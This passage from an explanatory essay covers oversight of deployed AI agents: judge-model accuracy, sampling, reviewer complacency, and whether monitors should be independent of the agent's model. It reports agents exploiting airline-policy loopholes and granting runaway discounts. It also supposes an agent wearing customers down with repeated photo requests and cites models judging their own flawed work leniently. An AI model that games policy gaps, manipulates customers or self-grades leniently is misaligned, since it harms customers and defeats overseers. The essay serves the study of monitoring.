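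The revised tasks may also influence how later agents read the policy. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes AI advisors trained on agents' results. On the task whose answer key accepts the upgrade, an agent with one set of advice gave up because the temporary charge seemed to exceed the customer's budget. With different advice, it completed both steps and passed, and the savings from the cheaper new flight more than covered the upgrade. When a benchmark's answer key settles an unclear rule, systems trained on the results can learn that interpretation, whether or not a real airline would agree with it.

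The failing mark seems unjustified as a verdict on compliance, because the model followed one reasonable reading of an unclear policy. Cancelling and rebooking is harder to defend, since the policy restricts cancellations too. Nobody can tell whether the upgrade served the airline's aims, because the airline is fictional and has no recorded reason for restricting changes. It might want to protect the price difference between tickets, or it might be happy to sell upgrades. Judging the model's behaviour depends mainly on whether it was open with the passenger about the cost and with the airline about how it made the change.

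A supervisor at a real airline could ask the company what it wants, which was not possible in the benchmark. If the airline wants to prevent every change, better wording may be enough. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes once the policy stated that it was meant to rule out any path to a modification. Cao's audit of the same benchmark's retail section suggests another remedy. The retail policy also had gaps, but they caused no failures because the order tools rejected a second change however the agent read the policy. The refund shop could use the same kind of guardrail to enforce its own firm limits.

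The scores themselves are only a rough guide. When Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other faults in the airline tasks, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for an earlier version of the test keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, partly because some answer keys contradicted the policy.

### Whether aims belong to oversight

A manager might object that making money is the manager's job, and that oversight should be about preventing harm and rule-breaking. The EU's AI Act partly supports this view, because the oversight it requires is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to profits. Another argument for this view is that a supervisor who has to worry about sales as well as safety may do both jobs badly.

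The objection is right that deciding how generous the shop should be, or whether it should use an agent at all, is management. But someone still has to judge whether the agent's conduct serves the aims management has chosen, and they would use the same traces and outside facts, and often the same powers, as someone judging whether it followed the rules. Claudius's discounts could have continued indefinitely if the only person watching had been looking for rule violations.

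A supervisor also needs to know the organisation's aims to apply its rules. The airline's policy did not cover upgrades followed by changes, and a supervisor could interpret that gap only by considering the policy's purpose. Organisations can divide the work between a compliance officer who checks the rules and a customer-service manager who checks the results, as long as each can see the other's evidence and one of them can stop the agent.

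The opposite worry is more serious. A supervisor loyal to the shop's aims may overlook harm to people outside it. In the example of the photographs, the shop lost money because each departing customer would have brought in $200 of future profit. The shop would break even at $120 per customer ($23,160 ÷ 193). If the average future profit is only $50, wearing customers down leaves the shop $13,510 better off. The behaviour then serves both the target and the shop's aim, so a supervisor who considers nothing else will approve it.

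This is why the law and honest dealing have to limit what the agent may do for the shop, rather than be weighed against profit. These limits are not enough if the supervisor never hears from the people they protect. Customers who give up after the second photograph leave a trace that looks like a closed request, and someone whose stolen card was used for an order may never have spoken to the agent. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need notice and a remedy as well as a way to complain.

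The shop could give notice by telling customers that an AI agent made the decision and explaining the decision. A customer could contest a refusal by asking for a clerk, who would need the authority to pay the claim. The supervisor should also contact a sample of the customers who abandoned their claims, because they are unlikely to complain and abandoned claims lower the cost per request.

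## How a running agent is evaluated, and how far the verdicts can be trusted

A supervisor needs a routine to judge 200,000 refund runs a month. The supervisor writes the shop's standards as criteria, chooses which runs to examine and gathers facts missing from the traces. A rule, a judge model or a person then decides each case. Experts check a sample of the judge model's verdicts, and someone acts on the runs that fail.

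### Writing the criteria

Two clerks could apply a reasonable standard such as "Treat customers considerately" differently to the same trace. They could both check a narrower one, such as "Do not ask for another photograph once one shows the fault." The shop also needs an open question, such as whether anything else about the run looks wrong, because an agent can be inconsiderate in ways nobody listed. Reviewers should be free to answer that the policy is unclear, so that they don't invent a rule to reach a verdict.

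*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading roughly a hundred traces by hand before using a judge model. Otherwise the judge will check for the kinds of failure someone else found in another system. Reading that many traces would take the shop a little over three hours and help it list the ways its agent fails, but it would need a separate sample to find out how common each one is.

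Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe how they built a judge model, the Universal Verifier, for agents that operate websites. They credit better criteria with about half of its gain in agreement with people. Several of their rules would also suit refunds:

- Include only what the task or policy requires. Models that write criteria often add demands of their own, which for refunds might be an apology in every message.
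- Count each mistake once. An agent that opens the wrong order will also get the amount and the delivery date wrong, but it has made one error.
- Write the criteria before looking at the run. A model that writes and applies them in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did.
- Say when a criterion applies. Checking the courier's record might matter only if the customer disputes the delivery date.
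- Search separately for actions nobody requested, such as closing the customer's account, because no list can cover them all.

Rosset and colleagues also grade how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the result. If the payment service is down, the refund agent can do everything right and the customer still gets no money. The reverse happened in a laboratory that Data & Society studied. An agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. By luck, its answer was close enough to pass, though the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

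### Choosing the runs

Software can apply simple rules to every run, and a judge model may be cheap enough to read them all. People have to take a sample. Suppose that 200 of the month's 200,000 runs are bad, or one in 1,000. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 runs contains none of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A clerk could spend 33 hours reading and have a 37% chance of finding no bad runs, even if they recognized every one they read. If a sample of 1,000 runs contains no bad ones, there could still be about 600 bad runs a month, by the 3/n rule.

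Clerks will find more failures if they check runs where trouble is likely, such as large refunds, accounts with several claims, complaints, and the first days after an update. But, as with deliberately difficult tests, those runs won't show how common failures are overall. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a random sample in which the auditor knows each run's chance of selection. The shop can then sample risky runs more often and correct for that when estimating the overall failure rate.

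For example, the shop might read 1,000 of the 20,000 requests above $150 and 1,000 of the other 180,000. Each large request in the sample stands for 20, and each smaller one for 180. If clerks find five bad runs among the large requests and one among the smaller, the estimated total is

(5 × 20) + (1 × 180) = 280

If they had missed the one small request, the estimate would have been 100. The shop shouldn't read much into a change of that size from one month to the next.

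### Supplying the context

To judge the $180 refund, a reviewer needs the policy in force at 14:02, the account's other claims and the payment company's record. Other facts become available only later. For instance, if the shop asks for the headphones back, staff can find out whether they were faulty.

A judge model can agree perfectly with experts and still be wrong, if they all lack the same fact. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a study in which three experts labelled 100 agent runs using exactly the information the judge models had, without seeing the judges' verdicts. This is a good way to test whether a judge reasons like an expert. But if the shop used it on the three-part $540 claim, one trace at a time, the judge and the experts would all approve every refund. Some of the shop's experts should work from the full account file instead.

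A reviewer can also have too much to read. Data & Society recounts a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, while trying to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. Rosset and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having their judge select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. When they gave two older judges a newer model without changing the rest of the design, agreement with people improved only modestly. To check the refund limit, a reviewer needs the amount and that day's policy, not the customer's 23 past orders.

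### Deciding by rule, judge model or person

A rule-based check is usually the best way to judge an agent's work when software can look up the answer. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic methods with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that inspected the final state of the application matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a judge model that read the agent's record matched it on 95. The judge model often had access to only part of what had appeared on the screen and had to infer the rest.

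The shop can use rules to check the refund limit, the delivery date, an account's daily total and duplicate payments. It can use a judge model for questions about language, such as whether a message misled the customer or whether the agent asked for another photograph when it already had enough evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests reserving human review for new kinds of failure, ambiguous cases, serious cases and cases the judge handles badly.

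### How closely judge models match experts

The share of verdicts on which a judge and an expert agree can be misleading. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 99.9% of the time and catches nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that approves everything scores, means agreement no better than chance.

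Judge models do well on narrow questions of fact. For *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of agents that do one another favours, two of the researchers labelled 50 tasks and settled their differences without seeing the judge's answers. The judge matched their labels on 98% of tasks when the question was whether an agent had carried out, approved or refused a request, and on 92% and 96% for two other factual questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. None of these questions was about whether the agent's conduct was acceptable.

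When the questions need more interpretation, experts disagree with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts assessed runs by teams of agents on four dimensions. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority verdict ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. On one dimension, the judge agreed with the majority much more (0.71) than the experts agreed with one another (0.40). A majority vote evens out individual differences in judgment, so the judge may be a good stand-in for the group. But if the shop's own experts agreed that poorly, the shop should rewrite the criterion before trusting anyone's verdicts on it.

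Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier on 106 runs, each labelled by at least two outside annotators. It agreed with the human verdict on whether the agent had succeeded about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.58, against 0.53 to 0.57). The verifier passed only 8% of the runs that people failed, compared with 40% and 60% for two older judges. It did even better on another 140 runs, but those results are less useful because the researchers had used those runs while developing it.

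The verifier also failed 31% of the runs that people passed. That may be acceptable for training an agent, where rewarding a failure can do more damage than overlooking a success. At the shop, a judge with that error rate would send clerks almost 62,000 good runs a month, so a judge can agree with people as well as they agree with one another and still be useless for a particular job.

After the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, after the verifier identified a problem they had missed. The verifier may have been right in most of these cases, but people can also defer to a confident explanation. Experts who check the shop's judge should record their own verdict before they read its reasons.

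### A judge whose warnings went nowhere

The closest published case to the refund agent is an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the agent's automatic checks with human review of whole conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate, which automatically passes or fails each conversation, had not failed any of the 100.

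In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. But the scoring form only had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should have checked the cart for dairy first, but the form had no category for safety.

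The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check. Nobody had connected the scores to the gate, so better categories alone would not have helped.

The study is more informative about the gate than about the model's judgement, although its title suggests a judge that detects a fifth of the problems. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the judge's warnings were false alarms. They also studied only one agent, in computer-generated conversations that gave extra weight to difficult situations. The faulty connection is still an easy mistake to repeat. The shop can check for it by disconnecting the payment tool, sending a known bad refund through the system, and seeing whether anything stops it.

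Human review missed defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but because most had no defect, they would have agreed on 74% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person caught a real defect that the other missed.

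### What a flag is worth

Suppose the refund agent's judge model catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Both figures sound impressive. With 200 bad runs in 200,000, a month looks like this:

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 1,998 | 2,178 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 197,802 | 197,822 |
| **Total** | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

Only 180 of about 2,180 flags, or 8%, are correct. The judge is 90 times as likely to flag a bad run as a good one, but good runs outnumber bad ones 999 to 1.

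Catching the last 20 bad runs would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%. When a failure is rare, the shop gains more precision from a judge that flags fewer good runs than from one that catches a few more bad ones.

An improper refund costs the shop $180 and delaying an honest customer costs $20, so holding a refund is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of being improper. Only 8% of the flagged refunds are improper. If clerks decide every held refund correctly, holding all the flagged refunds saves 180 × $180 = $32,400 and costs 1,998 × $20 = $39,960. The shop would lose $7,560 a month by acting on a judge that appeared excellent. With half as many false alarms, it would gain $12,420.

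The flags are still useful because reading all the flagged runs takes about 73 hours a month, compared with 6,700 for reading every run. The shop could hold only the largest flagged refunds and review the rest after payment. Clerks will also miss some bad runs. If they recognise 80% of the bad runs that the judge flags, the judge and the clerks together catch 144 of the 200.

### Correcting the failure rate

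Managers may want to know how often the agent fails, as well as which runs to look at. The judge flags 1.09% of runs, almost eleven times the true failure rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the flagged share with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Let b be the true share of bad runs and f the share that the judge flags. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of bad runs it flags, and c its specificity, the share of good runs it passes. Flags come from both kinds of run:

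f = s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

b = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the refund agent, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is correct.

The formula gives the exact answer here because the example assumes that the shop knows s and c. In practice, the shop has to estimate them from runs that experts have labelled, and when failures are rare, small errors in those estimates can change the result a lot. Suppose the shop believes its judge wrongly flags 1% of good runs, but the true figure is 1.1%. The formula then gives about 424 bad runs instead of 200. If the true figure is 0.9%, the formula gives a negative number. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, experts would have to label about 38,000 good runs.

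The correction works much better for common faults. If the agent left the expected payment date out of 10% of its messages, the same mistake about false alarms would move the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

It also needs a judge that can tell good runs from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge flags 40% of bad runs and 30% of good ones, the denominator is 0.1, so the formula multiplies any error in the measured share of runs flagged by ten. If the judge flags nothing, like the coffee brand's gate, the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate of bad runs is.

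Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining labels between good and bad runs to make the final estimate as precise as possible. To estimate the refund agent's failure rate, nearly all the labels should go to good runs, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty. The shop also wants to know how many bad runs the judge misses, but a random sample of a thousand runs contains only about one bad run. The shop can instead collect confirmed failures from complaints and past reviews. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, its true sensitivity for failures of that kind probably lies between 83% and 94%, though it may do worse on failures that nobody has noticed.

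These estimates can go out of date. The correction accounts for changes in how common bad runs are, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* argues that those rates depend on the runs the judge reads, so the shop generally can't carry them over from one agent to another. The result is mathematical and has not yet been tested with working judge models, but it gives the shop good reason to have experts label a fresh sample after any update that changes how the agent writes or how long its runs are.

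### Before the payment and after it

A supervisor can do part of the work before money leaves the shop, but some questions have no answer until later.

| Step | Before the payment | After the payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | Write them for known risks | Revise them for failures nobody expected |
| **Choice of runs** | Apply rules to every payment and hold the riskiest | Draw a random sample of the month's runs |
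| **Context** | Look up the current policy, the order and open claims | Add the payment record, complaints and the state of returned goods |
| **Verdict** | Decide whether this refund should go ahead | Look for unequal treatment and other patterns across customers |
| **Check on the judge** | Try it on past runs that experts have labelled | Compare it with experts on current runs |
| **Intervention** | Hold or refuse the refund, or pass it to a clerk | Compensate customers, recover money, change the instructions or withdraw the agent |

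Software can also judge a run while it is under way. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method that uses a judge's score after each of the agent's actions to decide whether to raise an alarm. A supervisor who gets an alarm could stop the agent before one mistake leads to others. The method limits the chance of a false alarm on a run that would have succeeded, but a limit of 1% would still allow about 2,000 false alarms a month at the shop.

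The response to a bad verdict should depend on how serious the failure is and whether it is likely to recur. A clerk can settle one doubtful refund. If several clerks report the same fault in a day, someone who controls the agent's instructions has to change them and search earlier runs for customers the fault affected. If the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts, whoever is on duty should pause it before investigating. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a common error the agent recovers from may deserve less attention than a rare one that does serious damage.

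### How well people review an agent's work

Escalating a case to a person helps only if the person notices what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

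Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

They rarely skipped the review altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required check, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 and recognised the defect in 30. One defect was in billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

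Programming skill affected how many of the silent defects people fixed, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. In the shop, a clerk who knows refunds well is probably a better reviewer than one who only knows the software.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it is worrying for clerks who review flagged refunds, because they see eleven good refunds for every bad one. The exact rates won't carry over to refunds, since the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and some participants put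 in less effort because the stakes felt low.

People who use agents for real work take shortcuts in overseeing them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, possibly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they reviewed, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed, and trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month.

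Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were regular users of agents. The interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations, which is fair, since nobody could read everything an agent produces. But some shortcuts are much safer than others. A clerk who reads "amount under $200; decision: approve" in the refund trace and approves on that basis has checked only the agent's own account. Looking up the current refund limit would take seconds and could catch a mistake.

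Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who approve requests all day stop reading them, and people who no longer do the underlying work forget how to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an "irony of automation" in 1983, since operators get less practice at taking over as a machine does more of the work. Data & Society similarly argues that an agent that is usually right can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

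Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agent. If its developer trains on approvals as a sign of success, the training will reward the confident, easy-to-skim summaries that tired clerks approve.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. That explains why adapting may be harder but doesn't show that people will fail to do it. Much of their evidence also comes from people who use AI for their own work, not from people whose job is to check it. Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the interview study and the Data & Society report, so the three don't independently confirm one another.

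### Remedies, and the few tests of them

Most of the proposed remedies either help reviewers notice the right things or protect their attention. Data & Society suggests that developers show a few useful cues instead of everything the agent does. Its example is a researcher who checks an analysis of walking flies by plotting the movements of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. A refund clerk's screen could similarly show the amount beside today's limit, along with any other open claims on the account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people review related actions as a batch, so the same clerk would see all three parts of the $540 claim.

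They also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. Some evidence supports this kind of friction. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think harder about a decision can reduce their overreliance on AI advice. But the experiment studied AI that gives advice, not agents that act, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems designed this way.

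Another proposal is to plant known errors among the cases that people review. The shop could add 20 bad refunds a month to the clerks' queue, with the payment tool disconnected. If the clerks caught 16, the share of bad refunds they catch overall could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to rate staff. Clerks might also learn to recognise the planted cases.

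Data & Society recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people with enough time, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward quick approval. They propose these measures without testing them.

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. In the next three, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better. The study was not designed to test a remedy, and every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants remained as confident as before, even when they missed a defect.

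Feedback takes little enough effort that the shop could try it anyway. It could have clerks decide 50 requests a week without seeing what the agent did, then compare the answers and discuss the differences. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work of this kind to preserve skill. The exercise would also give the shop new expert labels each week for checking the judge model.

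## Should the supervisor be independent of the agent's model and platform?

A shop that uses an AI supervisor to check its refund agent has to decide how much the two should have in common. The two main arguments for making the supervisor independent are that one closely resembling the agent may make the same mistakes, and one belonging to the agent's platform may not see what happens outside it.

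### Four degrees of distance

| Arrangement | At the shop | What agent and supervisor still share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks itself | The agent rates its own refund decision in the same conversation | Model, conversation and platform |
| A second copy checks it | The same model reads the trace in a new conversation | Model and platform |
| A different model checks it | The agent's platform sends the trace to another company's model | Platform, and any training data the two models have in common |
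| A system outside the platform checks it | The shop connects a separate supervisor to the agent, the order database and the payment system | Possibly the model |

A supervision product from outside the agent's platform may still run on the same model as the agent, so a company can switch supervision vendors without changing the model that evaluates the agent. The company should check separately whether the supervisor is independent of the agent's model and of its platform.

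### The argument from shared errors

The case for a different model has four premises:

1. A supervisor helps with a bad refund only if it objects when the agent approves one.
2. If agent and supervisor tend to go wrong on the same requests, the supervisor will approve many of the agent's mistakes.
3. Closely related models go wrong on the same requests more often than distant ones.
4. The more distant model is about as accurate as the closer one.

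If all four conditions are true, the more distant model will stop more bad refunds. The argument fails without the condition about accuracy, which is easy to forget.

To see why, take only the requests that the shop should refuse. Let p₁ be the chance that the agent approves one of them, p₂ the chance that the supervisor does, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. As Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out, the chance that both approve is

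p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the chance that the agent and supervisor both err if their errors are independent. The second is the increase due to correlation. If each approves 10% of bad requests, both approve 1% of them when ρ = 0 and 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) when ρ = 0.5. With 2,000 fraudulent requests a month, that means 110 get past both instead of 20. At ρ = 1, 200 get past both, and the supervisor stops nothing that the agent missed.

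Similar training is only one reason an agent and its supervisor might make the same mistakes. If both read an outdated refund limit from the agent's settings, both will approve payments above the new limit, even if they use models from different companies. A supervisor that looks up the current policy can catch the error, even if it is a copy of the agent.

### When a model judges its own work

Self-checking is convenient because the software only has to add a question to a conversation the model has already processed. This also costs less than sending the whole record to a model again.

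In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated actions more leniently when the actions appeared as the model's own earlier work than when they appeared as material from a user in a new conversation. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when it appeared as their own work. In another, a working program had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a broken one in a new conversation, but an 89% chance when the model wrote and rated the program in the same reply.

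Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. The model seems to be lenient mainly when the action appears in its own turns of the conversation, so the shop can avoid most of the leniency by giving the trace to a fresh copy of the model.

The bias is easy to miss in a trial. When models rated programs that another model had written, the self-checking format did as well as a new conversation. So if the shop tests self-checking on another agent's refunds, it may get better results than it will in use. Khullar and colleagues studied short tasks, so the size of the effect in long runs is uncertain.

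A supervisor that is a fresh copy of the agent's model, like the manager agent in Anthropic's vending business, still has the same training as the agent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', even after adjustments for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors.

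*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the options more directly, using 150 errors planted in a total of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts. Moving the review to a new conversation raised a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could be chance. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

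The reviewer may have found the extra errors because it was better, rather than because it was less similar. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight outside model, did no better than a copy. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews, so their records are harder to verify.

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own, but the evidence is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,312 judgements by four families of downloadable models, with no model judging its own output. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the others. The effect remained after several controls for quality. It shrank by 61% once the analysis included how predictable the text was to each judge, so much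 of it seems to be familiarity.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. But all five preferred AI-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The paper also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges a commercial interest in the question.

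A bias shared by all models could be worse for the shop than self-preference, because switching to another company's model wouldn't remove it. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a polished complaint might persuade both the agent and any AI supervisor.

### How much a different model family helps

The best evidence for using a different family comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured what a checker adds as

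gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model gets 70% of problems right, and 80% of the answers that a checker model accepts are right, the gain from checking is ten percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the model it checked, and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

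Bias may not explain the whole difference. Some newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check has less to add. The study also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, although Alibaba made both. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. A supervisor deciding whether a customer's headphones are really broken doesn't have that advantage.

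Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models were rather than grouping them by family. They had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

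Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, and it measured similarity on multiple-choice questions. But if the trend continues, buying a supervisor from another company will provide less protection as models improve.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much sharing a developer increases the chance that two models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for accuracy, having the same developer added only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and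 6.6 on the second, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies.

These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula, because two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no verdict automatically agree. But the study does show that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, so a supervisor from another company may still make the same mistakes as the agent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

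Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ, the correlation between mistakes, for pairs of models drawn from 15 downloadable models in five families. They tested true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

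The formula shows why the benefit is small. If the agent and supervisor each approve 10% of the shop's 2,000 fraudulent requests, about 85 get past both when the supervisor is from the same model family (ρ = 0.36) and about 67 when it is from a different one (ρ = 0.26). The different-family supervisor therefore stops 18 more. But if it approves 15% of fraudulent requests instead of 10%, about 86 get past both, roughly as many as with the same-family supervisor.

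Nor can the shop solve the problem by adding more judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member was right more often than the panel.

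Judges may differ more when they assess agents. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models made distinctive mistakes when checking agents' work. Some accepted partial evidence as full success, while others added requirements that were not in the criteria. A model's strictness also depended on the kind of task. Correlations from exam-style questions may therefore overstate how often two models would miss the same bad refund.

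The shop can find out by collecting refunds that its agent wrongly approved and counting how many each candidate supervisor would stop. This test captures the combined effect of accuracy and correlation without calculating ρ. The shop should also test each candidate on valid refunds, because a supervisor that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no expert labels. The shop could ask both models whether a refund is within policy and, separately, whether it breaks the policy. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In the researchers' tests of written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. It can't detect a shared error when each model's two answers are wrong but consistent with each other.

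### Where a vendor's controls end

The second argument for independence is coverage. A vendor's built-in controls can supervise what happens on its own platform. But when a company's agents work across several platforms, some failures will be visible only to a supervisor that monitors more than one platform.

Suppose the shop also uses another vendor's chat agent that can give store credit. A customer gets a $180 refund for the headphones from the refund agent and $180 in credit for the same pair from the chat agent. Each vendor's controls register one permitted action, but the shop has compensated the customer twice.

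A company may not know which agents it has. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that companies have to discover agents because nobody keeps a complete list. It warns that a system that covers only known agents "governs the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one". For example, an employee who connects a personal agent to the shop's order database is unlikely to register it with the supervisor.

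The argument is sound, but it supports wide coverage rather than independence itself. A simple rule in the shop's own records could block a second payment for the same order, whichever agent made it. An outside supervisor still misses unregistered agents unless it searches for them. A shop with only one agent gets little from a product that coordinates many.

### Guardian agents

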